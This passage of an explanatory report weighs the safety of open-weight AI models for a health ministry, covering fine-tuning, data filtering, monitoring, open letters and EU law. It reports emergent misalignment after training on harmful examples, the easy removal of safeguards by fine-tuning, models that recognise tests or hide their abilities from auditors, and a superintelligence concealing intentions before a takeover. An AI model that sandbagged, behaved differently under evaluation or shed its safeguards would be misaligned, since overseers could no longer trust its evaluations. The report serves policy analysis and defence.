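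In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same kind of code did not make the model broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant that quietly harms its user.

The most relevant follow-up for a health ministry is *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, among other things. Up to 40% of some models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A few wrong letters in a ministry's records probably wouldn't have this effect, because the training sets consisted of bad advice, while the records should contain only occasional errors. A contractor who supplied thousands of unchecked examples would be a greater danger.

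The damage also seems fairly easy to repair once someone notices it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore such a model's alignment, at least on the tests they used.

Checking each training example isn't a complete defence. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can give unsafe or discriminatory answers after fine-tuning on data that was appropriate in its original context. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on letters that include one recommending a high dose of morphine for a dying patient. The dose may be right for that patient, and a doctor reviewing the letter would approve it. If the model then suggests the same dose after a routine operation, the error comes from how it generalised from the letter.

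Attempts to repair a model can go wrong too. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made models unsafe, then tried to restore their safety and tested the results with 1,900 unsafe questions. Retraining only partly restored safety. The method that generally worked best also noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. Most attempts to make Gemma 2 unsafe had failed, and some of the repairs made it less safe than before. The ministry should therefore keep the original weights, rerun its full set of safety tests after every round of training, and go back to the earlier version if the new one fails.

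### The same power in other hands

Training works the same way whatever the intentions of the person running it. The method a ministry can use to stop a model from flattering doctors also lets a criminal stop it from refusing to help with crimes. Casper and colleagues concluded that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training. Developers who publish weights can realistically aim only to make this require a lot of both.

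A holder can currently change how a model behaves at little expense. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already offers thousands of altered models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. On Snowdon's refusal test, one such model refused 1.5% of unsafe requests, according to FriendliAI, while the smaller Snowdon model refused 97.8%.

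Governments can use the same methods on a larger scale. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that techniques for making models helpful and harmless also work for censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers are "safe", plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. A careful ministry would use a very similar method but put different items on the list.

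### Making good behaviour last

If anyone can train a model's refusals away, a developer might try to ensure that the model has no dangerous knowledge. Removing knowledge after training has worked badly so far. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that a little retraining can bring the knowledge back, because a model doesn't store it in one place that someone could delete.

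Researchers have therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. In a 2025 project called Deep Ignorance, the nonprofit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and others filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

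Filtering has known failures. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a search tool could partly defeat the protection. Results also depend on how the developer filters the data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in that model. They also point out that hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

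Filtering is a blunt instrument as well, as Anthropic acknowledges. A laboratory that develops vaccines may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else, and with filtering the developer would have to train a second model to provide it. If there were four sensitive subjects and customers needed every combination, the developer would have to train

2^4 = 16

separate models.

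*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this with a single training run. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, trained the model so that knowledge of each sensitive subject collected in its own module, a separate group of weights that the developer can switch on or off. With a module off, the model behaved roughly like one trained on filtered data. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. AE Studio says the protection also lasted when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in.

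Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this research in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The research is still preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used it in its products. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from related subjects. A developer would also have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, because anyone with the complete file could switch them on. The vaccine laboratory would then need a private copy under contract, so it would depend on the developer again.

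These methods also protect against only certain kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data can build lasting safeguards when it removes an entire field of science, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. A developer can leave out most texts about dangerous viruses, but no similar omission would make a model permanently honest, since dishonesty doesn't depend on specialised knowledge.

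### Whose values should count

This doesn't settle whom a model should be aligned to. Developers decide by default, because they do the original training. That has some advantages, since a developer can test more thoroughly than most holders and can consider harm to people outside any one institution. But a health ministry in another country didn't choose the developer, which may answer to a government whose aims the ministry rejects.

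The ministry has a better claim to decide how its service works. It knows local medicine and law, and in a democracy voters can eventually remove its leaders. Yet its interests can differ from those of its patients. During an epidemic, a government might want to hide the number of deaths, and could train its model to give every doctor a false figure. The model would then be well aligned with its holder but less safe for patients than the developer's original version.

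One response is to publish the values. The Public AI Constitution, which Chen and colleagues used, draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and anyone may use or modify it. The Frontier AI Research Lab lists 14 authors for the constitution and says it puts safety and ethics first. Publishing the text makes it easier to criticise, but doesn't give the public a say in what it requires. LawAI observes that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, don't come from a democratic process. A ministry could improve on this by having its parliament or a patients' council approve its model's principles.

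Even if everyone agreed completely on values, a holder's control over a model would still conflict with everyone else's safety. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests but released it under a licence that lets holders modify it. A hospital laboratory with full control of its copy could remove some refusals for a good reason, such as needing to discuss a dangerous pathogen in detail. But every other holder has the same control, and Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since the release.

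OpenAI therefore couldn't truthfully promise the public that no copy of gpt-oss would ever answer such requests. That promise is compatible with holders having full control only if retraining can't teach the model to give a useful answer. OpenAI seems to have understood this. Before the release, it trained a copy to behave maliciously and tested what that copy could do. It published the weights after concluding that the model didn't pose substantially more danger than models already available. That conclusion is about what gpt-oss can do after someone has removed its refusals, and a developer can still defend that kind of claim once the weights are public.

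## Who keeps a model safe after its release

The provider of a closed model can keep working on its safety for as long as people use it. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can watch for misuse, close accounts, add safeguards, repair faults and withdraw the model. When a developer publishes the weights, much of this work falls to whoever runs each copy, and nobody can do the rest.

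| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The provider can check all requests | Each host can check its own users, but nobody can check every copy |
| Blocking a user | The provider closes the account | A host can close an account, but nobody can stop a person who runs their own copy |
| Updating safeguards | The provider changes them for all customers | Each host or holder can change its own, but nobody can change them everywhere |
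| Repairing a fault | The provider replaces the model | The developer can publish a corrected version, which each holder may or may not install |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | The developer and download sites can remove their files, but nobody can delete the other copies |

Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face is a real barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also put an identifying pattern in the weights to help trace copies, though making the pattern survive modification is an unsolved problem. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

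The release that frees the ministry from Moonshot AI's later decisions also ends Moonshot's power to take Kimi K3 away from a criminal.

Some users see monitoring as the danger. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describes a dissident planning a protest with an AI model. If she uses a closed model, its provider can read her questions, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. His example shows that monitoring that can catch criminals can also expose dissidents. Gladstein, who trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation, admits that models small enough to run on a phone are still too weak for much of this work.

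### The letters of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, a group of technology companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed somewhat later.

The signatories argue that open weights give customers control over their data and let them adapt a model to their needs. They also expect openness to improve safety, because many researchers can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Closed models, they argue, can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The signatories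 concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

Anthropic, which had not signed, replied on 27 July in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He agreed that open weights give customers more control and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

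Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He added that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

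Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run free models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Still, they agree on more than the public argument suggested, because both favour rigorous evaluation. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. This difference matters a great deal for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw a released model if someone later demonstrates a harm.

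### Many examiners and the loss of recall

Outside examiners have found important faults in open-weight models, such as political censorship in Qwen and the less secure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for some clients. Bengio and colleagues say open release makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. In the British auditing game, a team with full access to the weights missed one of two models that were hiding their abilities.

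Finding a fault is only the first step, because weights, unlike source code, have no faulty line to correct. If the developer produces a better version, every holder still has to install it, and attackers can use the published description of the fault to attack old copies. Bengio and colleagues add that an open-weight model can help attackers look for weaknesses in similar closed ones.

A provider that hosts a model can add safeguards for all its users after release. When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back in July 2026, it applied a new classifier to every customer at once. Nobody could add a classifier to every copy of Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that could perform the same exploit task.

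Whether examiners make up for the loss of recall depends on whether the model's holder wants it repaired. A ministry whose model misreads dosages will want to know, and will install a corrected version if one exists. For faults like this, having many examiners may well be worth more than a provider's power to replace the model, especially if the provider is slow to admit mistakes. But a criminal who uses a copy for hacking won't install a correction. The signatories' argument is therefore fairly good for faults that harm the holder but weak for misuse by the holder, which is Amodei's main worry about open weights.

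### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers have begun to use open-weight models. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek's models to run attacks on organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write advanced malicious software. These reports don't show how much the open weights mattered, because hackers can also use DeepSeek through its own service, and attacks may have increased for other reasons.

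Open weights have also helped defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to its own copy of GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse material from the attack on the company. A safeguard that stops a closed model from discussing malicious code can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

Some experimental evidence suggests that attackers don't always have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in live contests, in which each side had to attack its opponent's systems and keep its own running. When a defence counted as successful only if the system also stayed available, the paper found no statistically significant difference between defenders' success and attackers' success at getting in. This doesn't prove that the sides were equal, and each contest lasted only 15 minutes, too short for many attacks with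 several stages. Hospitals can take weeks to install a security update, which gives an attacker far more time.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling in which a growing number of experts thought AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all of them and can't rely on a tool that often makes mistakes.

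*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that defenders who use open weights must still pay for machines, maintenance and checking results, even when the model is free. As an invented example, suppose a closed model costs a hospital $5,000 to run and reports 100 possible flaws, while an open-weight model costs $1,000 and reports 300. Both lists contain the same 50 real flaws. If staff time to check each report costs $100, the hospital spends $15,000 in total with the closed model and $31,000 with the open one. The open-weight model may still be the better choice for private code that the hospital can't send to an outside company.

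Commey offers a way to make the dispute more precise. If a developer withholds a model, people who want its abilities look for a substitute, such as a rival's model or stolen weights. Suppose a group finds substitutes at a steady rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt)

and this is also how much an immediate release would have raised its chance of having the ability by then. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, release has therefore raised each group's chance by

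e^(−0.95) ≈ 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers

e^(−0.70) ≈ 50 percentage points for defenders

With these values, withholding the model delays defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. But an amateur criminal with no other source gains the full 100 points from release, so the outcome depends on how many such amateurs there are and how much damage they do. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. This comparison doesn't settle who is right, but it identifies what someone would have to measure to find out.

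One of the four policies gives selected defenders the model first and releases it to everyone later. This helps only if they put their protection in place before the release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. With a six-month head start and Commey's value for attackers, a bank that needs three months on average has a 74% chance of finishing in time. A hospital that needs a year has a 32% chance. A head start therefore does least for the organisations that are slowest to protect themselves.

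Defenders may be worse off against biological attacks than against hacking. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly with widely available materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, far faster than anyone can vaccinate a country. The letter's argument about arming defenders is plausible for organisations that can repair their systems quickly, but much less so for pandemics.

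### What tests before release can settle

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to answer such questions, but testing can only partly answer them. If a model builds a working attack in a test, it has that ability, and a developer can compare the model with those already available. But no test can show how soon hospitals will install updates or how many criminals will download the model.

A good test result is also weaker evidence than a bad one. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Other people may later build better tools for the model, as Harvey did for Kimi K3's legal work, and a hacker could do something similar. The provider of a closed model can test it again when such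 tools appear and restrict it if necessary, but the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate them before release.

Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

Zhang recommends that testers first specify the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A test might show that a model gives little help to an amateur with $1,000 and a weekend, but this would be poor evidence of how much it would help a funded group with a laboratory and a year. A developer that reported only "low risk" would hide this difference.

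Precautions before release may achieve little. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Yet according to Martin, the model refused none of the hacking tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute gave it, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run. K3 had also attempted attacks in the July assessment despite its safeguards. The reduction may have made K3.1 Pro less dangerous than it would have been, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5.

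Comparing a new model with those already available has a further problem. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI found that its larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Zhang notes that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well, so one more release seemed to add little. But every developer can reason in this way. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over what came before, the total becomes

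1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

times the original, an increase of 63% that no single developer caused.

### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) took a third, neutral position. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable, but would rather let that become clear on its own than spend political effort on a ban.

Alexander argues that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after the first small one, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for a small disaster would be too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in this category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. But he thinks open-weight models add little to that danger, since they trail closed ones by about six months. If the closed models are aligned, they can use that lead to warn people and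 prepare.

He puts hacking in the other category. Criminals may do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more, though most past attackers were incompetent. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks he looked at was zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks an attack that killed two people instead of one would then be enough to cause a ban. He also thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong because of the freedom open weights offer.

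Alexander names the best objection himself: bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Suppose attacks occur at random about once every two years, and AI takes 18 months to go from doubling their effect to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attack in that time is

e^(−0.5 × 1.5) ≈ 47%

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well. If they became four times as frequent, the chance would fall to

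e^(−2 × 1.5) ≈ 5%

These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on his reply. He also expects hacking to alarm governments even without a biological attack.

He says less about what a later ban would achieve. It could stop new releases and make existing models harder to find, but it couldn't remove the copies people already had. If the first attack came a year after the release of the model that enabled it, attackers would also have every stronger model published in the meantime. Waiting is reasonable for harms that remain tolerable with all those models in circulation, which may be true of hacking but isn't true of a pandemic.

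### Responsibility and control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, thinks the debate focuses too much on the decision to release. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he argues that when harm occurs, responsibility should fall on the people who controlled the relevant choices. Model developers control training, testing and release. Download sites control what they check and display about a file. Product builders decide which data and tools the model can reach and when a person must approve an action. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

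He compares this with the rules for driving. Manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a drunk customer who then injures someone. He would block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with what people can already use, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would.

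The principle works well for products. Suppose K3 misreads a dosage and a patient takes too much of a drug. Moonshot controlled the training that produced the error, but the ministry decided whether a doctor had to check the dose, so both may bear some responsibility. The principle works less well for a criminal's private copy. Buytaert writes that open weights distribute control rather than eliminate it, but they do remove the power to withdraw a model. He recognises that release may be the last moment of meaningful control, yet his test demands clear evidence at that moment, when, as Krueger says, a lack of evidence proves little.

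By Buytaert's standard, a ministry that runs K3 takes on much of the work a provider would otherwise do:

- It has to log how staff use the model, protect those logs as carefully as patient records, and review a sample for errors and misuse.
- Someone has to follow announcements from Moonshot and outside researchers, and test any corrected version before doctors use it.
- When something goes wrong, a named person needs the authority to switch the model off. Staff must also be able to restore an earlier version and find the patients whose care the fault affected.

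Rare faults are the hardest part of this for a small organisation. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 100,000. The provider of a closed model that gives a billion answers a year has 10,000 chances to notice it, while the ministry, with two million answers, has 20. A clinic that runs its own copy and asks 5,000 questions a year would meet the fault about once in 20 years, and would probably take it for an isolated mistake. Holders of the same model could make up for much of this by sharing incident reports, but someone has to organise that.

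### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns some of these duties. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and applies to foreign developers who offer them in the EU, including as free downloads. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duties below.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and appoint an EU representative if based abroad |
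| Developer of a free and open-source model without systemic risk | Copyright policy and training-data summary only |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | All the general duties, plus testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model against theft |
| Someone who modifies a model with more than a third of its original training computing | A developer's duties, with documentation limited to the modification |
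| Someone who modifies a model with less | No duties as a model developer |

The open-source exemption covers fewer models than its name suggests. The licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model without paying, so Kimi K3's special terms for large hosting businesses probably disqualify it. The law also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model would pass that threshold after about 17.5 trillion tokens of training, and Alibaba very probably used more. Reaching China's proposed export limit would take about ten times as many tokens.

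Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Under it, they promise safeguards that suit the way they release a model and are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. They can release a model in stages, holding back the weights at first. After release, they must look for signs of harm. They can't read private users' requests, but they can collect incident reports, pay people who find faults, and search public forums and known malware for traces of the model. Their duty to protect the weights from theft ends once anyone can download them.

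WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. In serious cases the Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall can end the use of a closed model within hours. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own files and stop offering the service, but that won't delete other people's copies.

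The rules for modifying a model are unlikely to affect a ministry in an EU country. If it doesn't know how much computing the original training took, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. For the large Qwen model, that is about 5.8 trillion tokens of further training. A million referral letters of 500 tokens each come to less than a ten-thousandth of that. Cursor, by contrast, used roughly three times as much computing on Composer 2 as went into the base model, or about nine times the limit. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

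The ministry is more likely to acquire duties through what it does with the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that anyone whose modification produces a high-risk system may legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. Using the model to draft letters would probably not count as high-risk, but using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first would. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and that the rules for AI built into certain regulated products now start in August 2028.
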